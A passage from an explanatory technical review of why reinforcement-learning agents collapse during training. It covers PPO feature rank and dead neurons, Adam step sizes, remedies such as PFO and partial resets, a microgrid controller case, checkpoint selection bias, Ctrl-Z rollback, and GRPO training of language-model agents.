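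### The same action probabilities in every state

The pre-activations grew in every game and every robot task. The feature rank of the policy network later fell in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four robots, each with two activation functions). In some runs, the rank collapsed at the same time as the return. In Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high at that point, so the critic did not cause the collapse. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's rank collapsed first.

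In the collapsed Atari policies, the neurons in the last hidden layer were dead. With all features at zero, the output depends only on the output layer's constant terms, so the policy gives the same, nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. Further updates can change the constant terms, but this changes the probabilities in all states at once, so the agent can't learn to move left in one state and right in another. Around the time of the collapse, PPO made less and less progress on its objective with each batch, and capacity loss rose sharply.

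This is almost the opposite of overcommitment, where the entropy falls to nearly zero. With eight equally likely actions, the entropy is ln 8, or about 2.08, the highest possible value. An engineer who watched only the average entropy would conclude that the agent was still exploring well. An entropy bonus would not help, because the entropy is already close to its maximum. The engineer would have to check whether the action probabilities still differ between states to notice the problem.

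The simulated robots' policies produced action distributions that became nearly identical across states in some cases and varied explosively in others, so the account of identical, near-uniform actions applies mainly to Atari.

### When one state's update moves another past its limit

PPO's clipping rule, with a limit of 10% on Atari, is supposed to prevent such drastic changes. Tang and Berseth pointed out that it doesn't prevent them in states outside the current batch. Moalla and colleagues show that when the features are poor, updates for one state can also push the policy past the limit in another state from the same batch.

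They demonstrate this with two states, x and y, and a network that has only one working feature. Suppose the feature is 1 in x and 3 in y. The probability of the first of two actions is then

1/(1 + e^(−d × feature)),

where d is the difference between the two actions' weights. At the start d is 0, so the probability is 50% in both states. The action has an advantage of 1 in both, and the algorithm should stop raising its probability at 55%. The updates alternate between x and y. With a learning rate of 0.1, the result is:

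| After | Probability in x | Probability in y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First update on x | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Second update on x | 54.98% | 64.5% |
| Third update on x | 57.4% | 71.0% |

The first update on x pushes the probability in y past its limit. The clipping rule then sets the gradient for y to zero, so the updates on y do nothing. But x is still below its own limit, and each update on x pushes y further past its limit. When the updates on both states stop, the probability in y is 71%, although no update on y has changed it. If the two states relied on separate features, the first update on x would have left y at 50%.

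A feature can also have opposite signs in the two states. Raising the action's probability in x then lowers it in y, even though the action is good in both. This can't happen with ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, but it can with tanh, the other activation function the researchers used for the robots.

The full-size agents' probabilities also moved past the clipping limit. Moalla and colleagues found no clear link between feature quality and the size of this overshoot while the features were still diverse, but the overshoot grew much larger close to the collapse. In the robot tasks, the ratios of new to old probabilities went towards zero and infinity, and the researchers had to cap them at 10⁻¹² and 10¹² to plot them. They suspect that poor features weaken the clipping rule and that the resulting large updates make the features even worse, but they claim this only for the period around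 the collapse.

### How Adam can take an outsized step

Large updates can also come from Adam, the optimizer that most PPO implementations use. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then changes the parameter by

learning rate × m/√v.

If the gradient is constant, m/√v is 1 and the step equals the learning rate. At each update, m keeps a fraction β₁ of its old value and takes the rest from the new gradient, and v does the same with β₂. The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand.

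Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, worked out what happens when the gradient suddenly grows after a quiet period. Suppose it has been 1 for a long time and jumps to 100. At the next update,

m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9

v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100² ≈ 11.0

m/√v ≈ 10.9/3.32 ≈ 3.3.

The step is more than three times the learning rate. If β₂ is also 0.9, v is about 1,001 and m/√v is only 0.34. With the usual values, the steps keep growing for a while if the gradient stays at 100:

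| Updates since the jump | Step ÷ learning rate, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | Step ÷ learning rate, both 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

When the two values are equal, the step cannot exceed the learning rate, because both averages weight the gradients identically. The average of a set of numbers is never larger than the square root of the average of their squares.

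A gradual increase also causes a smaller version of the problem. If the gradient grows by 0.1% per update, v lags behind, and the steps stay about 70% larger than the learning rate for as long as the growth continues.

Ellis and colleagues measured jumps much smaller than a hundredfold. When PPO played Craftax, a survival game, the overall size of the gradient rose by about 29% after each new batch of data. By the same formula, that would make the steps at most 27% too large. A single parameter's gradient may jump much more than the overall gradient, and an average over many batches can hide rare extremes. So Adam could still trigger some collapses, but these measurements do not show that it does.

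### Equal values, full resets and relative time steps

In 2023, after finding that PPO can collapse when it trains for longer than usual, Dohare, Lan and Mahmood proposed setting Adam's β₁ and β₂ to the same value. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) tested this setting on a simulated ant, with 100 runs per method. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With the tuned Adam, PPO did much better but still declined after the first two changes.

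Even with constant friction, the average return of standard PPO rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

A small test on a car-racing game was less encouraging. In *Self-Driving Car Racing* (2024), PPO reached an average score of 800 within 400,000 steps and became unstable after 600,000. With both values at 0.99, it reached 700 in under 100,000 steps but then collapsed very quickly. The researchers suspected that the values still needed tuning.

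Another approach is to clear Adam's averages whenever the learning target changes. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, tried this with Rainbow, which usually computes its targets from a copy of the network that it replaces every 8,000 updates. Just before a replacement, Adam's average gradient was partly aligned with the current gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.39. Just after it, the similarity was −0.002, so the old average was almost unrelated to the new gradient's direction. Clearing the averages at each replacement improved the score in most of 12 Atari games, with ten seeds per game, and helped more than clearing them at random moments.

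Ellis and colleagues propose *Adam-Rel* (Adam with relative time steps), which keeps the averages but resets Adam's count of updates, t, to zero when a new batch arrives or the target network changes. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t. Without a reset, this correction has no effect late in training. In the example with a jump to 100, the reset reduces the first step from 3.3 to 1.04 times the learning rate. If the gradient does not jump, the first step is only 0.32 times the learning rate, so Adam-Rel also works as a temporary cut in the learning rate.

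Across ten Atari games with ten seeds each, DQN reached 65.7% with Adam-Rel, 28.8% with ordinary Adam and 23.5% with full resets, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. With PPO, Adam-Rel beat ordinary Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. Full resets clearly lowered PPO's score, and equal values did not improve it.

Full resets do harm because, right after one, m is proportional to the latest gradient and √v to its size. After correction, every parameter therefore moves by exactly the learning rate, whether its gradient is large or almost pure noise. DQN makes enough updates between resets to build up useful averages, but PPO often makes only 16.

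This doesn't explain why full resets helped Rainbow in one study and hurt DQN in the other. Ellis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the games that Asadi and colleagues had used. Their agents with full resets earned about the same returns as in the earlier study, but those with ordinary Adam earned more. The benefit of resets may therefore depend on how well researchers tune the baseline.

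In these tests, Ellis and colleagues measured the score after training runs of ordinary length, and they did not set out to study collapse. Their results don't contradict the ant experiment, where equal values postponed a decline that appeared only in longer runs.

### Limiting changes in the features

Moalla and colleagues tested a more direct remedy, *Proximal Feature Optimization*, or PFO. It adds a penalty to PPO's usual loss:

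weight × average of ‖current pre-activations − old pre-activations‖²,

where the old values come from the policy that collected the batch. If a pre-activation moves from 2 to 5 during a round of updates, for example, it adds 9 to the sum. The penalty discourages large changes inside the network, whereas PPO's clipping rule concerns only the output. It uses pre-activations rather than features because a dead neuron's output stays at zero and gives no gradient, while its pre-activation can still change.

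PFO prevented the collapse in all 15 runs on each of Phoenix and NameThisGame (five seeds for each of three numbers of passes). It also raised the feature rank, reduced the number of dead neurons, lowered capacity loss and kept the probabilities from moving as far past the clipping limit. The researchers set the penalty's weight to a power of ten that made the penalty about as large as PPO's own objective, and did not tune it further.

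They also tried both changes to Adam, setting its two decay rates to 0.9 and fully resetting it after each batch. On Atari, these changes reduced the pre-activations, raised the rank and sometimes improved the return, but did not prevent the collapse. The changes also led to poor results on Gravitar.

Another option was to let the policy and the critic share all layers except the last. This helped on Phoenix and NameThisGame, where rewards are frequent, but on Gravitar, where they are rare, the shared features collapsed, and the policy collapsed with them. To check whether rare rewards were the reason, the researchers randomly hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing layers became harmful there too.

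PFO resembles Tang and Berseth's penalty on churn, but theirs applies to the network's outputs, and no experiment here compares the two.

### Reviving neurons in long runs

Loss of plasticity also occurs in supervised learning. Dohare and colleagues trained image classifiers on a long sequence of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two new kinds of object. The networks were up to 88% accurate on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The later tasks were no harder, so the networks must have become worse at learning.

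In the ant experiment with constant friction, most of the network's neurons became inactive, the rank fell and the weights kept growing. *L2 regularisation*, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update, stopped the growth and reduced the decline in return. But it made the weights so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour.

The researchers had more success when they combined weak L2 regularisation with *continual backpropagation*. Continual backpropagation estimates how much each neuron contributes by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally gives the least useful neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement does not immediately disturb the other neurons. In one image network, it replaced about one neuron per 200 updates in a layer of 512. With both methods,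 the ant kept improving throughout 50 million steps.

Replacing whole neurons can itself destabilise much longer runs. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, trained an ant for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. Their method, CPR, moves each neuron's incoming weights part of the way towards random new values:

new weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × random weights.

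The fraction r is largest for neurons with small gradients, which the method treats as the least useful. The researchers counted a collapse when the return dropped at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed there for at least 4 million steps. CPR was the only method that had no collapse in 15 seeds. Training with ordinary Adam ended with an average return below zero.

The number of collapses depends on how large a drop in return counts as one. With a threshold of 4,000, CPR had none, while Adam and every method that replaces whole neurons collapsed in more than 40% of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, CPR and two of the methods that replace whole neurons had none, though a policy that never reaches a high return can hardly fall that far.

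Other methods try to keep gradients at a useful size in every layer, which is harder in deep networks. If every layer shrinks the gradient by 20%, only 11% of it is left after ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn. If every layer enlarges it by 20%, it becomes six times as large over the same ten layers. A network with *dynamical isometry* avoids both problems because signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer.

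*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tests a modified optimizer, AdamO, on PPO agents that cycle through four simplified Atari games. Standard PPO gradually lost its ability to learn, while agents trained with AdamO kept it across eight seeds and with either of two activation functions. The same was true of convolutional networks, the usual type for images, on another set of arcade games. Because the games kept changing, the results are better evidence about adapting to new tasks than about a collapse within a single task.

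A simpler method keeps every weight within a fixed range. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that PPO's return gradually fell in several long robot runs while the policy changed more from one round to the next. With clipping, these changes stayed small and the agents kept improving. The published curves cover only the robots on which standard PPO collapsed, so they don't show whether clipping worsens results on the others.

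### A shrinking exploration range

A robot's policy can also become harder to train because its exploration noise shrinks. Many PPO agents learn the standard deviation of this noise, σ, and a small σ makes the gradients large, as in Zhang, Li and Li's one-step task. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) connects this effect to loss of plasticity.

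They prove that, under certain conditions, the size of the gradient grows at least in proportion to 1/σ, and its sharpness, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move, grows at least in proportion to 1/σ². Plain gradient descent usually becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1 and the sharpness rises from 100 to 10,000, the highest stable learning rate drops from 0.02 to 0.0002.

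To test the formulas, the researchers trained a simulated robot arm with 30 seeds and reset σ to its initial value every 500 rounds. The gradient and the sharpness changed with σ at about the predicted rates. Because the researchers changed σ themselves, this is evidence that σ affects both quantities and doesn't just change along with them.

Grieco and colleagues then repeated the ant experiment with changing friction, using 100 seeds. In standard PPO, σ collapsed along with the return. L2 regularisation and continual backpropagation both kept σ higher, although neither method was designed to. Two further experiments changed one thing at a time:

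- PPO with the same shrinking σ, but with a learning rate that fell in proportion to σ², no longer collapsed. Its return stagnated slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.
- PPO without L2 regularisation, but with σ forced to follow the values from a run with it, performed about as well as the run with L2 regularisation.

The first result suggests that the collapse and the failure to adapt are partly separate problems. Smaller steps prevented the collapse, but the agent still had too little exploration noise to find a better gait after the friction changed. The second result suggests that L2 regularisation helps this ant mainly by keeping σ high.

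The researchers go further and conclude that σ alone fully explains why such remedies work. The ant experiment is too narrow to support that general claim. Equal returns do not show that the networks had equally healthy features, and a larger σ also gives the agent more varied data. The explanation can't apply to Moalla and colleagues' Atari agents, which choose from a list of actions and have no σ. Those agents' collapsed policies were also close to uniform, so they were choosing actions almost at random rather than exploring too little.

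For robots, though, resetting σ to 1 is a simple remedy. Grieco and colleagues locked one joint of a trained arm and continued training. Agents that restarted with a σ of 1 adapted much better than agents with an entropy bonus or no help. The team then tested one policy per method on a real arm with 50 target positions. The policy trained with the reset scored 0.045 on average, and the others scored about −0.01.

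### What remains correlation

Moalla and colleagues prevented the collapse with PFO, a penalty on changes in the pre-activations, which is good evidence that the features contribute to it. But PFO improved the rank, the number of dead neurons, the pre-activations and the clipping together, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. The researchers also do not know why the features deteriorate.

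Bad play may cause some of the decline in rank. The researchers measured rank on the states the current policy visited. An agent that loses early sees fewer kinds of state, which could lower the rank even in a healthy network. The measurement of capacity loss does not have this problem, because it uses the same data for every checkpoint.

Inactive neurons don't fully explain the collapses either. In the 400-million-step ant runs, continual backpropagation kept the share of inactive neurons almost as flat as CPR did, yet performance still collapsed. Dohare and colleagues also found that in image classification, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made the loss of plasticity worse, even though the number of dead neurons, weight size and rank were about the same as without it.

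A learning curve can flatten even when the network has not lost plasticity. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that some of PPO's plateaus occurred because the agent's batches had become too poor a sample of the true objective, not because of lost capacity or poor exploration. An update that improved the loss on the batch therefore no longer reliably improved the policy. Reviving neurons would not address this cause, but collecting more data from parallel copies of the environment could.

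## A microgrid controller: the best policy of a run, lost two episodes later

An agent can lose its best policy within a few rounds of updates and later settle on a worse one. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2026) reports such a loss in a PPO agent that ran the electricity supply of 1,000 simulated households in Rockhampton, Australia. The simulated microgrid, a local network with its own generators and storage, was also connected to the main grid.

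Every hour the agent receives 11 numbers, including the storage levels, the available solar and wind power, electricity prices and whether the main grid is working. It can then charge or discharge a battery at up to 530 kW, and use electricity to make hydrogen or turn stored hydrogen back into electricity. It can also run a diesel generator, but only during a grid outage. The main grid covers any remaining shortage and buys any surplus.

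The reward for each hour, in Australian dollars, is

export income − grid purchases − running costs − 5 × unserved demand in kWh − storage penalty.

Diesel power costs A$0.20 per kWh, so leaving households without power is 25 times as expensive as running the generator. The penalty for very full or very empty storage never exceeds 1.5 cents an hour.

The software changes impossible commands to possible ones, and the reward doesn't penalize the agent for giving them. For example, if the battery can deliver only 95 kW for the next hour, the software reduces a 530 kW discharge command to 95 kW. Every command above 95 kW then has the same result, so the agent can't learn from the reward which of them was closer to feasible. A safety override can weaken a cooling controller's learning signal in the same way.

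### Three hundred simulated years

Atef and colleagues trained the agent for 300 episodes, each of which replayed the same year of hourly data with random outages and starting storage levels. They report these returns:

| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| 95 | −8,938, the best of the run |
| 97 | −1,246,934 |
| 115 | −1,400,100, the lowest after the collapse |
| 116–150 | −1.38 to −1.31 million |
| 151–210 | −1.38 to −0.78 million |
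| 211–300 | −0.65 million to −22,000 |
| 300 | −22,079 |

PPO collected 4,096 steps before each round of updates, so two 8,760-step episodes contained about four rounds. Each round made 10 passes over 16 small batches, so PPO updated the parameters roughly 700 times between the best episode and the collapse.

Atef and colleagues suggest three possible causes: an overly large policy update, an unstable critic, or an interaction between the updates and the correction of impossible commands. They could not test these explanations because the surviving records lack the learning rates, the optimizer settings and each episode's return.

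### A stable but worse policy

The standard deviation of the return fell from 294,847 over the first 96 episodes to 3,848 over the last 90. The return therefore varied much less by the end, but this does not show that the agent had recovered completely, because a steady return can still be low. A policy that earned exactly −22,000 every year would have a standard deviation of zero and still be worse than one that earned −9,000.

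The average in the final part of training was −22,157, which is 13,219 below the best episode. That gap is 3.4 times the standard deviation late in training, so ordinary variation around the final level is unlikely to explain it.

The late standard deviation of 3,848 is also hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the return was still around −0.65 million near episode 211. Even if only one episode had that return and the other 89 were all at −22,000, the standard deviation would be about 66,000. The reported figure probably covers a shorter period at the end of the run.

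The policy changed at least twice during each simulated year, so the best return, −8,938, came from more than one policy. To find the best policy, an engineer would have had to save the parameters around episode 95 and test them separately.

### An unknown checkpoint

After training, Atef and colleagues ran the controller for one year. It made A$195,691 from electricity trading after running costs and met 99.77% of demand. They don't know which checkpoint produced these results, or whether the agent was still adding exploration noise to its actions.

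This matters because the annual results do not fit the training record. The controller left 9,254 kWh of demand unserved, so by the published reward formula the year should score about

195,691 − 5 × 9,254 ≈ 149,000.

The best training return was −8,938. The difference could come from switching off exploration noise, a different checkpoint or a different version of the reward. We therefore can't judge from these results how well either the episode-95 policy or the final policy works. The test also used the same year of data as training, so it gives no evidence about performance in a year with different weather.

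With only one seed, we also can't tell how often PPO collapses on this task or whether it usually recovers. One collapse in one run is statistically compatible with a true collapse rate from about 3% to 100%. Atef and colleagues recommend at least five seeds in future. Five would help, but if the true collapse rate is 20%, there is still a 33% chance that none of the five runs collapses. The rate can also depend heavily on the task. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, five of the eight seeds collapsed on one task, but none collapsed on another, Reacher.

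### Saving and testing checkpoints

The simplest protection is to save the agent regularly. The microgrid agent's two networks together have about 140,000 parameters, so a checkpoint would take up less than 2 megabytes, even with Adam's running averages included. Saving one after every episode would take about half a gigabyte for the whole run.

A checkpoint is more useful with a record of the run and step that produced it. In *AutoRL* (2026), a system in which AI agents manage reinforcement learning runs, each resumed run records its parent run and the checkpoint it started from. If a run resumes from step 100, its active history includes the parent's results only up to that step, but the abandoned run's later results remain available for study. A similar record would have shown which microgrid policy produced the annual results.

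The next step is to test the checkpoints on episodes that the agent does not train on. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared three ways to choose a policy from a PPO run, which were to take the last one, the one with the best recent training returns, or the one with the best average over five separate test episodes. They limited the resources for testing to about 20% of those used for training. The table shows how often the separately tested choice was better, leaving out ties. The columns group the comparisons by how far the current policy had fallen below the best so far, on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier for the lunar lander and the walker.

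| Comparison | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the last policy | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Better than the choice from training returns | 75% | 88% | 92% |

Separate tests are therefore most useful when a run is unstable. If the return rarely falls, the last policy is usually good enough and the tests may not be worth running.

The same 20% budget would allow 60 simulated test years in the microgrid run. With five years per test, the engineer could test 12 checkpoints, or one every 25 episodes. The tests at episodes 75 and 100 would miss the peak at episode 95. With one year per test, the engineer could test every five episodes, including episode 95, but each score would be noisier.

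*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) selects checkpoints with almost no added computation. It scores each one by the model's results on the hardest few percent of its recent training examples. But these scores come from training data, which was the less reliable basis for selection in the PPO study.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses among a run's checkpoints by combining an imperfect score that is easy to compute with a limited number of accurate checks. Across 39 runs with nine checkpoints each, the checkpoint chosen by the easy score alone was on average 12.9 percentage points less accurate than the best one. Using 64 accurate checks to correct the easy scores reduced the gap to 2.8 points, and using 1,024 reduced it to 0.8. A more elaborate method, which stopped checking the weaker checkpoints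 early, did no better than spreading the checks evenly.

### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score creates a bias, even if every test is fair. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true average return of 1,000, and each score has a standard error of about 95, as in the earlier example with 10 test episodes.

Each score has a 5% chance of being more than 1.64 standard errors too high, which here means above 1,156. The chance that at least one of the 20 is that high is

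1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

For 20 independent scores with bell-shaped errors, the highest is expected to lie about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore score about

1,000 + 1.87 × 95 ≈ 1,177,

although it is no better than the others. With 100 equal checkpoints, the expected error rises to about 2.5 standard errors. If one checkpoint is much better than the rest, the bias is smaller because luck has less influence on which one wins.

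The remedy is to choose the best-scoring checkpoint first and then test it on new episodes. In the example, the new score will be around 1,000 on average. This second test gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen policy's average score, although it does not improve the choice. It takes fairly little compute because only one checkpoint needs it.

*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) follows this procedure. The researchers chose one of six checkpoints using 150 development examples, and only then tested it on 945 others. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) also keeps its benchmark tasks out of the selection. Its researchers point out that a method that deteriorates late in training can still get a good result this way, because they judge it at an earlier checkpoint, so they analyse the full training curves separately.

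*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives an example of how far a model's best score can fall when it is tested on more questions. A language model that answers questions with a search tool peaked at 66.7% and 41.7% on two sets of about 36 questions each. On 500 questions per set, the same model scored 55.6% and 35.0%. The 95% margin of error for a score near 50% is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and about 4 points with 500. The drops are consistent with selection bias, but it may not be the only cause. Two later evaluations, both with 500 questions per set, gave the model overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not resolved the difference.

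The effect can be much smaller. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) recalculated 24 sets of results with different selection rules. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average by 0.52 points over using one checkpoint for all. Compared with a fixed stopping point, it raised the baselines by 1.98 points and the paper's own methods by 1.71. Some of this gain may be real, since a fixed stopping point can miss a better policy. The main rankings stayed the same, but several differences of less than one point reversed.

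### Stopping early or starting again from a better policy

*Early stopping* ends a run when the test score has not improved for a set number of tests or episodes. In the microgrid run, a rule that allowed 20 episodes without improvement would have ended training at episode 115, the lowest point of the collapse. The engineer could then have used the checkpoint from episode 95 and skipped the remaining 185 episodes, none of which produced a better return.

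The same rule could end other runs too early. If it allowed only a short time without improvement, it would have stopped SpaceBok's three-dimensional training during the long oscillations, before the agent found a solution. Early stopping comes from supervised learning and is harder to apply when the agent collects its own data, because a changed policy can lead to new data from which the agent learns something better.

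An engineer who wants to continue training can restore an earlier checkpoint, which is called *rollback*, and it usually makes sense to lower the learning rate at the same time. Lowering the rate without a rollback would mostly slow the recovery of the collapsed policy. If the engineer rolls back but changes nothing else, the agent may collapse again, and it will repeat exactly the same collapse if the checkpoint also restores the state of the random number generator and the computation is deterministic.

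For the microgrid, Atef and colleagues recommend a tighter clipping limit than the 25% they used, explicit control of the learning rate and a cap on gradient size. These changes might prevent another collapse, but nobody has tested them on this task.

### Ctrl-Z

Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019), in *Ctrl-Z*, automated rollback. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the agent for 30 episodes.
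2. Freeze it, play 20 test episodes, and save the network and the returns.
3. Compare these returns with those of every earlier checkpoint.
4. If the current policy is clearly worse than any of them, restore the checkpoint that beats it by the widest margin.

The comparison uses a statistic from the Mann-Whitney test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. It pairs each of the 20 current returns with each of the 20 older ones and calculates

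ρ = pairs in which the current return is higher / 400.

Two equally good policies have a ρ of about 0.5. Ctrl-Z restores an older policy if ρ is below 0.1, for example if the current policy's return is higher in only 32 of the 400 pairs (ρ = 0.08). Because ρ depends only on which return in each pair is higher, one extreme return can't dominate it.

A threshold of 0.1 makes false alarms very unlikely. With 20 episodes each, the ρ of two equal policies has a standard deviation of about 0.09, so 0.1 is more than four standard deviations below the mean. But Ctrl-Z also doesn't respond to moderate losses. If returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300, the average has to fall by about 540 before ρ is expected to reach 0.1. The method can still detect a slow decline eventually, because it compares the agent with all earlier checkpoints and not just the latest.

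Dasagi and colleagues tested Ctrl-Z on six simulated robot tasks. They randomly changed each setting of the learning algorithm to between 50% and 150% of its usual value, which made instability more likely. Ctrl-Z improved DDPG's average reward on five of the six tasks and did not significantly reduce TD3's. When they doubled DDPG's learning rate, agents with Ctrl-Z recovered from drops in reward much faster than agents without it. The benefit for a well-tuned agent is less clear, since TD3, the more stable algorithm, gained little.

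Two fifths of the episodes were tests, but Dasagi and colleagues counted them in the budget of one million steps. They also added the test data to the replay buffer and trained the agent on it. With PPO, data from a policy that has just been discarded would be less useful for training.

### Accepting or blending each update

Reward profiling, the filter by Ahmed and colleagues, keeps whichever policy scores best in a few test episodes. Its *Lookback* rule compares the old policy with the new one, *Mix-up* compares the old policy with a blend of the two, and *Three-Points* compares all three.

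The researchers tested these rules with five short episodes per policy, five seeds and 100,000 steps of training. Three-Points added about 20% to the running time. The results were mixed, as these examples of the final return show:

| Task and algorithm | No profiling | Lookback | Mix-up | Three-Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, DDPG | 141 ± 114 | 279 ± 137 | 412 ± 150 | 378 ± 115 |
| Car racing, TRPO | −73 ± 24 | −15 ± 11 | 31 ± 45 | 42 ± 46 |
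| Two-legged walker (Box2D), TRPO | 105 ± 57 | −35 ± 11 | −18 ± 7 | −28 ± 16 |
| Hopper, TRPO | 1,196 ± 465 | 857 ± 526 | 647 ± 284 | 724 ± 219 |

With DDPG, at least one of the three rules improved the average return on each of the eight tasks. With PPO and TRPO, the unmodified algorithm had the highest average in at least eight of 16 cases. Both algorithms already limit how far an update can move the policy, so an extra filter may find fewer harmful updates to correct and block more useful ones. Picking the best of three rules for each task also makes profiling look somewhat better than it is, just as picking the best of several checkpoints gives too high a score.

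On the two-legged walker, all three rules reduced the variation between seeds but turned the return from positive to negative. In the microgrid's final episodes, the variance was also lower and the policy worse.

More accurate tests did not always help. With DDPG on the hopper, the rule accepted many bad updates when each policy was tested for 10 or 20 episodes. Using 50 to 100 test episodes worked best, and using 200 made learning slow. With TD3 on a simulated humanoid, 200 test episodes left the learning curve almost flat. Ahmed and colleagues think accurate scores make the rule too strict, because it then rarely accepts a policy that is temporarily worse.

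### When going back does harm

An agent's score sometimes has to fall before it can improve. Suppose a walker scores 1,000 with a shuffle and could score 3,000 with a proper stride, but every gait in between scores 800. Lookback with perfect scores would reject every small step towards the stride. Ctrl-Z is more permissive because it lets the agent train for 30 episodes before each test, but it too would undo a large drop in score that lasted longer than that.

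Dasagi and colleagues argue that rollback can encourage exploration, because an agent that can return to a good policy loses less by trying riskier ones. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning system for folding clothes with robots, gives some practical support. On four occasions, its developer went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on all the data collected since, including data from the newer policies. This reliably got the policy out of poor solutions where continuous training had left it stuck. The developer reports no controlled comparison, so the extra data may have mattered more than the older parameters. The result still suggests keeping the new data when restoring an old policy, if the algorithm can use it.

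Testing policies is harder outside a simulator. On a real microgrid, Ctrl-Z's 20 test episodes would take 20 years if each covered a full year. Tests of a few days would be practical, but they could miss mistakes in managing hydrogen, which the system can store for much longer. Testing a bad policy can also leave households without power, even if the algorithm rejects the policy afterwards.

Rollback also can't undo what happened before anyone noticed the collapse. Under Ctrl-Z's schedule, the microgrid agent would have been tested after training episodes 90 and 120, so the collapse at episode 97 would have gone unnoticed for 24 simulated years. The restored policy would have come from episode 90 or earlier.

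A simple alarm on the hourly reward could have reacted sooner. The average fell from about −1 per hour in episode 95 to −142 in episode 97, a drop that should be visible within days. But a few days of bad decisions can still do damage, so a controller that learns on a real site also needs limits on its actions.

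## Language models: reward that climbs and then collapses

A language model can also reach a high score during reinforcement learning and then lose it. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of one), and an episode is a complete answer. On a checkable task, a program supplies the reward, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running tests on code the model wrote.

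Many developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which needs no critic. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues point out that a critic for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself, and that its estimates are hard to make reliable for long answers. GRPO instead has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them:

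advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipping.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, which is why questions the model had mastered dropped out of training in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.

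Groups with identical rewards become more common as the model improves. With eight answers per group, a model that solves a question half the time gets identical rewards in under 1% of groups. The share rises to 43% at a success rate of 90% and to 92% at 99%. In a catalogue of failed runs, Verma suggests discarding such groups, giving partial credit or sampling at least 16 answers per group. At a success rate of 90%, sampling 16 answers instead of eight reduces the share of useless groups from 43% to 19%.

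### Shopping agents that stopped buying

Because a whole answer shares one reward, a good result also reinforces any bad steps that came before it. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that act over many turns. One of its tasks is WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent gets a request, such as a women's loose black top in size large for under $40, then searches, opens product pages, selects options and clicks to buy. *C3* trains a four-billion-parameter model and tests it on the same 500 requests throughout training.

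A common remedy is a *process reward*, which scores individual steps as well as the result. In one run, PPO received a penalty at each turn in which the agent gave an invalid command or repeated an earlier search. The run reached a success rate of 69.0% and then collapsed:

| | Checkpoint 259 | Checkpoint 319 | Checkpoint 399 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful purchases | 69.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% |
| Truncated responses | 0.2% | 66.6% | 86.2% |
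| Median length of the last reasoning passage (characters) | 328 | 7,962 | 8,432 |
| Completed turns per attempt | 18.9 | 11.2 | 7.7 |

The agent had stopped finishing its reasoning. The last passage ran on until it hit the length limit, so the agent never made its next click. Invalid commands, which the penalty targeted, stayed fairly stable.

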